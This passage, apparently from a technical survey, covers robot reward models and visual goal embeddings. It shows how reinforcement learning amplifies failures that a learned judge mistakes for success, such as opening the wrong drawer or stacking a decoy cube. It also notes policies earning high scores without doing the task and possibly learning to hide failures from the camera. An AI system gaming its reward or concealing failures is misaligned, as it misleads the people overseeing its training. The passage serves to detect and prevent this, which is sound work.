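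The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier's final answers and say that their argument implies nothing about its inner layers. They cite other researchers' finding that robust networks rarely give similar class scores to images of different classes, which fits the more recognisable metamers. A goal representation's verdict corresponds to a classifier's final answer, so the trade-off applies to it directly. Adversarial training of the encoder may remove strange collisions, but it presumably also weakens the embedding's response to small changes, including a missing key. The counterfactual pairs test this directly.

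### Generating images from an embedding

Generating images from an embedding is another way to see what it has lost. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw images that match a given embedding (*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*). Each run starts from different noise, so one embedding yields many images. The embedding probably contains what stays the same across these images and not what varies.

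They checked that the images were faithful by encoding them again. For one encoder, DINO, the embedding of a generated image was almost always closer to the embedding used to generate it than to that of any other image in a set of 50,000.

The generated images help to settle whether the projection head removes features so that the encoder can keep them, a question raised in the section on encoders trained on images. When Bordes and colleagues generated images from embeddings taken after the head, only the overall subject stayed the same and the surroundings varied. Images from embeddings taken before the head kept much more, including an object's scale and whether the picture was in colour, even though training had varied those properties. Classifiers were also 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when trained on embeddings from before the head than from after it. The embedding from before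 the head is therefore the better starting point for a goal representation.

For the tray, the designer could generate 100 images from the goal's embedding and count how many show a key. If 50 do and 50 don't, the embedding has probably lost the information about the key. If all 100 do, the embedding may have kept it, or the generator may draw a key regardless because nearly every tray in its training images had one. To tell which, the designer could generate images from the embedding of a tray without a key. If the generator is using information about the key from the embedding, it should leave the key out.

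Like a probe, a generator can pick up a feature that barely affects the distance, so even if its images always show the key correctly, the success test may not respond when the key is missing. Li, Zhao and colleagues found a related gap when they trained the generator along with the encoder instead of keeping it fixed. The rebuilt images were very slightly more accurate, but the MMVP-VLM score was 27.4% instead of 32.6%. They think the image embeddings had drifted away from the caption embeddings that MMVP-VLM compares them with.

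The method also takes more work than the others. Each encoder needs its own generator, trained on images like those the robot will see. A generator trained on general photographs might draw a plausible tray with errors in the small details that the designer wants to check.

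## Judging success reports while a policy is being trained

The tests in the previous section measure how often a representation confuses good scenes with bad ones in a fixed collection of images, but training changes the scenes it has to judge. A policy that earns reward for trays without a key will produce more of them, so a blind spot that affected a few attempts at the start can affect many by the end. The share of finished trays may rise at the same time, which makes the problem easy to miss.

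### Why a blind spot grows

Designers usually start from a policy that already works some of the time and limit how far training can move it. One standard way to write this is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for a whole attempt, π₀ is the initial policy, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. A smaller β permits more movement. The best solution multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use this result to predict which failures training will multiply.

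The reward for the tray robot from the first section is minus the embedding distance to the goal. We assume that 10% of its first attempts finish the tray, 20% put the mug in place without the key, and 70% do neither. In the table, we use 1/β = 3 and ignore the light.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | e^(3r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tray | 10% | 0 | 1.00 | 35.4% |
| Mug in place, no key | 20% | −0.1 | 0.74 | 52.4% |
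| Neither | 70% | −1.005 | 0.05 | 12.2% |

Finished trays become more than three times as common, and trays without a key go from a fifth of all attempts to over half. Trays without a key increase even though they score below finished trays, because they score far above the average attempt, which scores −0.72. At the start of training, an outcome's share grows at a relative rate equal to its average reward minus the average reward over all attempts. That rate is +0.72 for finished trays, +0.62 for trays without a key and −0.28 for the rest.

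With stronger training, trays without a key peak at about 54% of attempts, when only 5% of attempts produce neither these nor finished trays. Their share then falls slowly, because only the difference of 0.1 still favors finished trays. If the encoder ignored the key, that difference would be zero, and trays without a key would stay twice as common as finished ones however long training lasted.

The formula only reweights behaviour the initial policy already shows. Real training also produces new behaviour, so the formula is better at predicting which outcomes will grow than how much they will grow.

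### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested this with reward models that work from written instructions. One of them, Robometer, takes the instruction and eight frames of video and outputs a probability of success at the last frame. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

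The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's probability as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies using either the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened or a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. The simulator recorded the true outcomes on 512 test attempts.

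| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% margins range from 3.4 to 4.7 points, so the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen a clear improvement with every reward.

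Over five Robometer runs using a policy with a different starting point, 302 attempts that had previously failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

The problem would be worse if the robot's own reports were the only evidence. Robometer's published training recipe counts a probability above 0.6 as success and ends the attempt there, so 0.6 has the same role as the success threshold ε. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule accepted 73% of true successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. If those rates also held for the policies in the table, the robot would have reported success in 26% of attempts before Robometer training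 and 43% afterwards. The true success rates were 17% and 27%. Because the rule also rejects some true successes, slightly over half of the reported successes would have been false both times.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers built a matching cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition.

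| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. This is strong evidence that they differ but a rough estimate of how much.

Not every learned reward had this effect. In a simpler set of experiments, where training could only select among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, and in none of the six that paired the drawer task with an older reward model, LIV. They sometimes came to make up most of the attempts. In one run with Robometer, they rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. This happens under strong optimisation when wrong-object attempts have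 the highest scores. A designer would notice the fall in success, but the milder pattern in the first table is harder to detect.

### How a good accuracy figure hides the failure

A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

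On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But there were 424 failures, of which 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure:

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

Robometer was therefore good at distinguishing successes from attempts that achieved little (0.914), but close to chance at distinguishing them from attempts that opened the wrong drawer (0.539). A model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success could still score 0.83 overall by ranking all other failures below every success. If only 5% of failures were wrong-object failures, it could score 0.95.

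For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, although its overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

Other evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a useful guide to the success of policies trained with it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained RoboReward-8B to score a video of an attempt from 1 to 5. In three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of several reward models on recorded attempts and the success of the policies trained with them. On a physical robot, training with RoboReward-8B raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, and at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%. When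 a person supplied the rewards, success reached 90% and 75%, respectively.

The two sets of results are compatible. RoboReward-8B also raised success in the cabinet experiment, and Lee and colleagues measured how often their policies succeeded, not how they failed. Their drawer was apparently the only one in the scene, so the robot couldn't open the wrong one. Accuracy on recorded attempts can therefore predict whether a policy will improve without showing which mistakes the policy will learn.

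### Two cubes that look alike

The growth rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so it can be used to make predictions before training. Luo and colleagues tested this with a task in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or nearly the same red. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes, not between either score and that of the average attempt.

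These are Robometer's average scores for the initial policy's stacks.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Blue decoy | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Swapping the target for the near-red decoy changes the score by 0.03 to 0.06, while taking the same cube from the other position changes it by 0.15 to 0.18. Position should make no difference, but its effect is at least two and a half times that of swapping the cube.

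With a near-red decoy in the second position, the wrong stack scores 0.67 and the right one 0.55. The researchers predicted more wrong stacks, and training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, the right stack scores 0.73 and the wrong one 0.52. They predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%. In a third arrangement, they put the target first and used both decoys in training. The policy chose one position for both, and on average that choice favoured the target. Wrong stacks again fell to 0%, as predicted.

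The swapped arrangement also shows a weakness in the simpler form of the rule, which compares wrong stacks with all attempts. A wrong stack there scored 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34, so this comparison would have raised a false alarm. A designer needs some idea of what the policy would do if it weren't failing in this way.

The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine studies of full training on the drawer and stacking tasks, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions beforehand. The size of the change was less predictable. For the drawer policy, reweighting the initial attempts predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the actual rises averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight training runs.

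### Putting the other objects back

If a wrong-object attempt scores well because it moved something the instruction doesn't mention, undoing that movement should lower its score. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every unmentioned object to its initial position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. The average score for successful attempts barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61.

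Training on the re-rendered reward raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had multiplied the number of wrong stacks, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

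Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Giving no reward when an unmentioned object moved was much worse, and training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

This repair works for attempts on the wrong object, but it would not catch a tray without a key. In that case the robot has left a required object alone, so putting the other objects back changes nothing. The method also makes the reward ignore what happens to unmentioned objects. A robot that opened the right drawer and knocked over a vase would score as if the vase were still standing. With a goal image, the person's list of features would have to specify which objects to put back, and training would have to run in a simulator.

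### How well current models recognise success

The drawer experiments used only a few reward models, whereas *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or edited. Each model saw the recording and the instruction and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

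| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Guardian | Trained to detect robot failures | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Trained to score robot attempts | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained to detect robot failures | 0.51 |

The best model got about a quarter of its judgements wrong. Results were better when the outcome depended on where an object had moved and much worse when it depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its slot, no model scored above 0.60.

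The five specialised models all scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the gaps were tiny. RoboReward-8B scored 0.619 and its base model 0.675. On Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, RoboReward-8B did better than its base model, with average errors of 0.665 and 0.892 on the five-point scale. The training data may be one reason. Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created them by pairing successful videos with instructions that the videos don't fulfil and by cutting videos short. Most of their benchmark's sources went through the same process, although people checked the labels. Leaving these artificial failures out of training raised a smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark, but made almost no difference on the part that contains natural failures (0.806 and 0.797).

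Guardian shows a similar pattern. Its release also included test sets that label failures by type, including "wrong object manipulated" and wrong placement. In FailBench, Guardian scored 0.85 on a set made up of those two types, the highest of any model, but the failures in that set came from editing successful recordings. Outside its own two test sets, Guardian averaged 0.596, compared with 0.639 for its base model. So a high score on artificial wrong-object failures is weak evidence that a model will detect natural ones.

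Navasardyan and colleagues also checked a small share of the errors by hand. Their impression was that models usually detected when a robot had used the wrong object, and more often missed a slipped grasp or an object released in the wrong place. That seems to conflict with the drawer results, but they present it as an informal reading, mostly of one model's errors, and Robometer was not among the 13. Objects of different kinds or colours are also easier to tell apart than two drawers that differ mainly in height. Training also makes whichever failures the judge misses more common, even if they are rare in a collection of recordings.

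Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that when robots learned from scratch using the judgements of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, their policies quickly learned to earn high scores without doing the task. Their own model, SOLE-R1, writes out what has changed at each step before estimating progress. Robots trained only on its estimates learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, while those trained on each of the strong existing models learned fewer than 10.

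SOLE-R1's training videos include simulated attempts with random mistakes and real recordings with sections played backwards, to teach it to recognise lost progress. Neither technique deliberately shows the right action on the wrong object. Its greater resistance to cheating in general may therefore not stop it from giving a policy credit for acting on the wrong drawer.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Its paired judgements covered four situations: movement that has no effect, a broken requirement such as the wrong destination, a goal reached and then lost, and a missing view of the decisive moment. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering recordings, but scores given during an attempt tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than the state of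 the task. Liang and colleagues point out that a common test, which checks whether scores rise through a successful demonstration, has the same weakness, because any score that rises with time would pass.

They conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how strongly training optimizes against it. Accepting one bad attempt does little harm when someone is filtering recordings, but a policy rewarded for that attempt will repeat it.

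### Hidden, merged or misread

A false success has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What has gone wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing view | The frames don't show whether the task is done | Ask a person to judge from exactly the frames the model receives |
| Over-invariance | The frames show it, but the model's internal features barely change | Use counterfactual pairs, and train a probe on the features |
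| Misread instruction | The features change, but the model connects the words to the wrong thing | Keep the frames and change the instruction |

Returning the upper drawer to its initial position cut the score by two thirds, so the frames must show that drawer and Robometer must respond to it. A missing view therefore does not explain the drawer result. Changing the instruction gives more information, and Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 attempts this way.

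| Instruction | Score when the middle drawer was opened | Score when only the top drawer was opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction names the top drawer, it scores attempts that open the middle drawer higher than attempts that open the top one. RoboReward-8B does the same, with average scores of 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one still ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

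Luo and colleagues call this a grounding failure, meaning that the model doesn't connect the words to the right object. Their test can't show why. Robometer's features may be nearly the same whichever drawer is open, which would be over-invariance, or they may differ while the model fails to use the word "middle". Training a probe on the features to tell which drawer is open would help distinguish these explanations. The near-red cube looks more like over-invariance, because Robometer clearly penalised the blue cube but hardly penalised the near-red one. However, a loose interpretation of "bright red" would produce the same scores.

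FailBench includes errors whose source is just as hard to identify. In one case, a robot tried to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. The grapes appeared to be held in one camera view but were visibly still on the table in two others. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. In another case, an apple fell on its way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty in every later frame, yet the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. The model's input contained the decisive evidence both times, but we can't tell from its written reasoning whether its encoder lost that evidence or a later stage ignored it.

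The results on the assembly tasks are even less clear, because nobody reported how well people do from the same frames. Some of the evidence may be too small for the model to see. When Navasardyan and colleagues used a model to find the part of the picture that decides the outcome and cropped the video to it, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but spoiled 160, so it sometimes removed something useful.

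Lee and colleagues describe a similar borderline case, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. They call the hovering obvious in one passage and the final frame ambiguous in another. If the frame was ambiguous, the evaluation needs another camera angle rather than a better encoder. The model's score doesn't reflect this ambiguity, and Liang and colleagues found that none of their 27 models signalled when the decisive view was missing.

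A robot that compares image embeddings has no instruction to misread, but it may still lack a necessary view, and its goal image can be interpreted in the several ways described in the second section.

### Checks before training

Luo and colleagues turned the growth rule into a check that needs one set of attempts by the initial policy. They used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, which is few enough for a person to label by watching the videos. For a goal representation, the labels can come from the list of features.

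1. Run the initial policy from a range of starting scenes, and label each attempt as a success or by the feature that is wrong, such as "key missing".
2. Score every attempt with the exact reward that training will use, including any threshold or rule for ending early.
3. For each kind of failure, compare its average reward with the average over all attempts and with the average for successes.
4. Treat a failure that scores above the successes as a serious warning. If it scores only above the average attempt, work out what the policy would be doing instead, as in the stacking task.

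On the physical robot, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts and 0.34 for successes. The check would therefore have given a warning before any training.

The check can't cover a failure that the initial policy never produces. A kind of failure that is absent from 512 attempts could still have a rate of up to about 0.6%, and training can introduce new kinds. Staged examples of every fault on the list are therefore worth adding and scoring too.

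The designer can also adapt the instruction test by keeping the videos and changing the goal image. If the new goal image shows a tray without a key, attempts that leave out the key should get higher rewards than those that include it. If the rewards hardly change, the representation gives the key too little weight.

### Checks during training

Whoever monitors training should count each kind of failure separately, using evidence that doesn't come from the reward. In a simulator, the true positions are available. On a physical robot, a person can label a random sample of attempts at intervals. A second learned judge is a weaker substitute, especially if it uses the same encoder as the reward, because it will probably accept the same failed attempts.

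Each checkpoint needs enough labelled attempts to show a change in the failure rate. If a failure rises from 14% of attempts to 25%, as in the drawer task, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points with 100 labelled attempts at each of two checkpoints, so the 11-point rise is barely distinguishable from chance. With 400 at each, the standard error is 2.8 points.

A quicker check is to watch the highest-scoring attempts, since training reinforces whatever scores best. Watching the top 16 in the second drawer study would have exposed the problem immediately. The random sample is still needed, because the top attempts don't show how common a failure is, and a failure can become more common without appearing among them.

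The average reward is a poor way to detect that a policy is learning the wrong goal. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 in the policies that learned to open the wrong drawer and by 0.127 in those trained on the re-rendered reward, which did not learn to do so. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds, while success was up by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. Stopping after any of those rounds would have given up some of the improvement and kept some of the added failures.

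Attempts need their own label when the camera can't see the moment that determines success. Counting them as successes rewards the robot for blocking the camera when it fails, and counting them as failures can teach it to avoid a good method that happens to block the camera. The designer can leave them out of training or use a second camera to check whether they succeeded. If these attempts become more common during training, the robot may have learned to hide failures behind its arm.

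## Repairing the representation and asking the person what matters

If the tests show that the tray robot accepts trays without a key, the right repair depends on where information about the key was lost. The pair test and the probe can usually show this.

| What the tests found | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A missing key moves the embedding further than any nuisance does, but ε is larger still | Lower ε | Labelled scenes |
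| A probe finds the key, but the distance hardly responds to it | Change the weights in the comparison | The person's time (20 to 150 answers in the experiments below) |
| Even a flexible probe can't find the key | Retrain the encoder or add a second one | Computing time, suitable images and a full set of new tests |
| Nobody had listed the key | Ask the person | Questions, and some wrong answers |

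Lowering ε or changing the weights does not change the encoder. A retrained encoder gives every image a new embedding, so the designer has to encode the goal image again, choose a new ε and repeat the tests for every feature, not only for the key.

### Keeping several invariances side by side

Contrastive training makes an encoder ignore whatever differs between two altered views of an image, so the designer has to choose the alterations before knowing every task. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning) that avoids part of that choice. One large network processes the image, and several small networks, called heads, each turn the result into a separate embedding. One embedding ignores every alteration, and each of the others ignores all but one.

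With two alterations, rotation and colour, the software makes four views of each image.

| View | Rotation | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Random |
| 2 | New | New |
| 3 | Same as view 1 | New |
| 4 | New | Same as view 1 |

Training pulls views 1 and 2 together in the head that ignores both rotation and colour. In the rotation head, it pulls views 1 and 3 together and pushes away views 2 and 4, along with views of other images. The rotation head can separate view 3 from view 4 only by recording how far each is turned, and it can match view 3 to view 1 only by ignoring colour. The colour head learns to record colour and ignore rotation. The large network feeds all the heads, so it has to keep both features.

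Xiao and colleagues compared LooC with MoCo, a standard contrastive method. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen output of the large network, one to identify which of four ways an image was rotated and one to recognise 100 kinds of object.

| Training | Which way the image is turned | Kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo, without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, with rotated views | 43.3% | 79.4% |
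| MoCo, with both views turned by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC, with rotated views | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Random guessing would identify the rotation 25% of the time, so training on rotated views cut MoCo's advantage over chance by about half. Rotating both views by the same angle hardly helped, even though training then no longer directly rewarded the encoder for ignoring rotation. LooC was trained on rotated views and still captured rotation better than a network trained without them.

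Separate colour and rotation embeddings also helped distinguish 1,010 species of plants and animals, where colour often matters. Accuracy was 36.2% with MoCo, 44.0% with LooC, and 46.1% with a version of LooC that joins the separate embeddings. Some of the gain comes from having more heads. In a comparison with three alterations, adding heads to MoCo raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 43.4%, while LooC with the joined embeddings reached 45.9%.

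Xiao and colleagues found that joining all the embeddings isn't always best when they tested the third alteration, texture. They trained classifiers on different combinations of embeddings. One test used species, and another used photographs spoiled by noise, blur or bad weather.

| Embeddings used | Species | Spoiled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The one that ignores all three alterations | 38.5% | 48.0% |
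| That one and colour | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| That one and rotation | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| That one and texture | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| All four | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Every extra embedding improved species classification. But on corrupted photographs, adding the texture embedding lowered accuracy, probably because the classifier had learned from clean photographs to rely on textures that noise and blur disturb. A designer who expected corrupted photographs would keep the rotation embedding and leave out the texture one.

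Separate embeddings would make the weighted distance from the second section practical for a learned encoder. If zᵢ is the embedding from head i, the comparison becomes

d(s, g)² = Σᵢ wᵢ ‖zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(g)‖²

For the tray, the alterations could be moving the mug to the other side, changing its shade, and removing the key, made in a simulator or an image editor. Three heads would each record one of these features and ignore the other two, and setting each head's weight to 0 or 1 would select one of the eight readings of the photograph. This goes beyond the evidence, because Xiao and colleagues tested classifiers, which can learn their own weights, rather than distances.

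The method also needs an alteration for every feature, so the designer has to know during training which features future tasks might depend on. If nobody altered the key, no head is specifically trained to record it. An encoder could instead take a description of the task as a second input and adjust its embedding accordingly, which would avoid a separate head for each feature. But the description would have to mention the key, and the robot would have to encode the goal image and the camera's view with the same description for the two embeddings to be comparable.

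### Restoring detail to a trained encoder

If the encoder has lost all information about the key, one possible repair is un2CLIP, which Li and colleagues used to improve CLIP's scores on deliberately confusing image pairs. It starts from unCLIP, a diffusion model trained to generate images from CLIP embeddings. Training unCLIP updates the generator while the encoder stays fixed, whereas un2CLIP updates the encoder while the generator stays fixed.

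In each step, the software adds random noise n to a photograph x. The frozen generator G then estimates the noise from the noisy picture x_t, the noise level t and the photograph's embedding E(x). The encoder's weights change to reduce the error

‖n − G(x_t, t, E(x))‖²

If the embedding records which way a dog is facing, the generator can better judge what belongs to the dog and what is noise. Li and colleagues justify this with mutual information, the measure used earlier for contrastive training:

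I(x; E(x)) = H(x) − H(x | E(x))

H(x) is the uncertainty about which photograph x is, and H(x | E(x)) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding E(x) is known. The encoder can't change H(x), so it can add information about the photograph only by reducing H(x | E(x)). A smaller noise error is an approximate sign that H(x | E(x)) has fallen.

The repair took 15 to 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs, depending on the encoder. It also needs a generator built for that encoder. Li and colleagues found ready-made ones for two CLIP models, but for SigLIP they spent about five days adapting an existing image generator on the same hardware.

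The encoder also got worse at other things. These are its scores for naming what a photograph shows, without training on the categories.

| Photographs | Original CLIP | After un2CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 75.5% | 62.4% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 63.3% |
| Aircraft models | 31.7% | 22.0% |

DIVA, the similar method mentioned earlier, kept the ImageNet score at 75.5% but improved less on the confusing pairs. Li and colleagues expected some drop in scores, because classification rewards an encoder for discarding details that don't affect an object's name. A goal representation doesn't need to name cars, so the lower scores may not matter. But they show that the repair changed much more than the missing details, so every test needs repeating.

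For the tray, a more serious weakness is that the training has no information about which details the person needs. As with an autoencoder, it favours whatever helps the generator most, which is more likely to be the lamp than the key. Even after the repair, CLIP got two-thirds of the confusing pairs wrong. If the designer knows that the key matters, a more direct approach is to train the encoder on labelled trays with and without a key, as SCALE does with the simulator's true states.

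Retraining can restore information about the key only because the encoder processes the original images again. A designer who saved disk space by storing only the embeddings of past attempts would have nothing to retrain on, so the images are worth keeping.

### What it means to match a person's representation

Both repairs so far leave the choice of features to the designer. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that robots should learn it from the people they work for. They reviewed over 100 papers and proposed a measure of how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's, φ_H, which holds the aspects of a scene the person attends to for a task. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

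ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

F is a linear map, the sum runs over the possible scenes, dim(φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's embedding has, and λ sets the penalty for each number. The first term is close to zero when a linear map can recover everything the person attends to, so it penalises over-invariance. The second penalises irrelevant detail. Bobu and colleagues want F to be linear because learning a complicated map would take many answers from the person. They also want people to be able to understand the representation, though the formula doesn't measure that.

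Suppose the person attends only to the mug's side and the key. The four-number tray embedding holds the side, the shade, the key (as 0.1 or 0) and the light. F can copy the first number and multiply the third by ten, which leaves no error and gives ψ = −4λ. Removing the shade and the light raises ψ to −2λ. Removing the key as well would reduce the penalty by another λ but create an error that no F can correct.

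Like a probe, F can rescale a faint feature, so a robot that uses the plain Euclidean distance between φ(s) and φ(g) can have a perfect first term and still accept a tray without a key. The robot can avoid this error by comparing Fᵀφ(s) with Fᵀφ(g) in its success test.

Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure in a representation improves alignment but takes more human effort. They cite earlier work in which a person taught features one at a time, and the alignment error was a third of that with raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the error was about the same as with raw observations, so teaching features badly may not improve alignment.

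### Learning the weights from a person's comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two results than to say what made one better. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, use such comparisons to adjust a visual encoder, with a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning). Each question uses three videos of a task. The person ranks them, and the ranking shows which of two videos, j or k, is more like a third, i, in the respects the person cares about. RAPL assumes that the probability of answering j is

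e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)))

and adjusts the encoder to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. The distance d matches the frames of one video to those of another at the lowest total cost, much as the Wasserstein distance does in bisimulation.

The tray robot from the first section shows the effect, with still images in place of videos. Let i be the goal image, j a finished tray in the brightest light (0.15 from i) and k a tray without a key in the dimmest light (0.1 from i). The formula gives a 49% probability that the person picks j. The person picks j, so training increases the key's effect on the distance and reduces the lamp's. If training brought the distance to 1 for the missing key and 0 for the lamp, the probability would be 73%.

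After training, the robot compares its own video with videos of the task done well and gets a higher reward the more closely the frames match. This lets it learn preferences about the route as well as the result. In one simulated task, the person wanted an object pushed to a goal area without entering a forbidden zone. An encoder trained on 500 demonstrations, with Euclidean distance to the goal image as its reward, gave high rewards to videos that crossed the zone, because the goal image shows only where the object should end up.

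In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects together to a goal area. The simulated person answered according to a fixed formula for the reward. After 150 answers, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as one trained directly on that formula. Robots trained with a reward model learned from the same answers, or with several standard encoders and the same frame-matching method, succeeded about 10% of the time at best. The improvement therefore came from adjusting the encoder. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, reports results with fewer answers.

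| Answers from the simulated person | Robot's success |
|---|---|
| 25 | 45% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 150 | 70% |

In a harder version, the simulated person cared about the objects' shape, and colour was a distraction. The robot trained with RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the alternatives again succeeded about 10% of the time at most. The person's answers had trained RAPL's representation to use shape.

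The extended paper also reports a test with a physical robot and a real person. The robot had already learned three tasks from demonstrations but often did them in ways the person disliked, such as putting its gripper inside a cup. The person gave 20 rankings for each task. RAPL fit a reward to these rankings and used it to generate 200 more automatically. The robot's policy then learned from the generated rankings. The table gives the share of 15 trials that the person judged good.

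| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Reward predictor, 20 rankings | Reward predictor, 60 rankings | Person's own 100 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Put a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pick up a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 trials, only the improvement on the cup is clearly larger than chance would explain. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, so collecting 20 would take about a tenth of a day.

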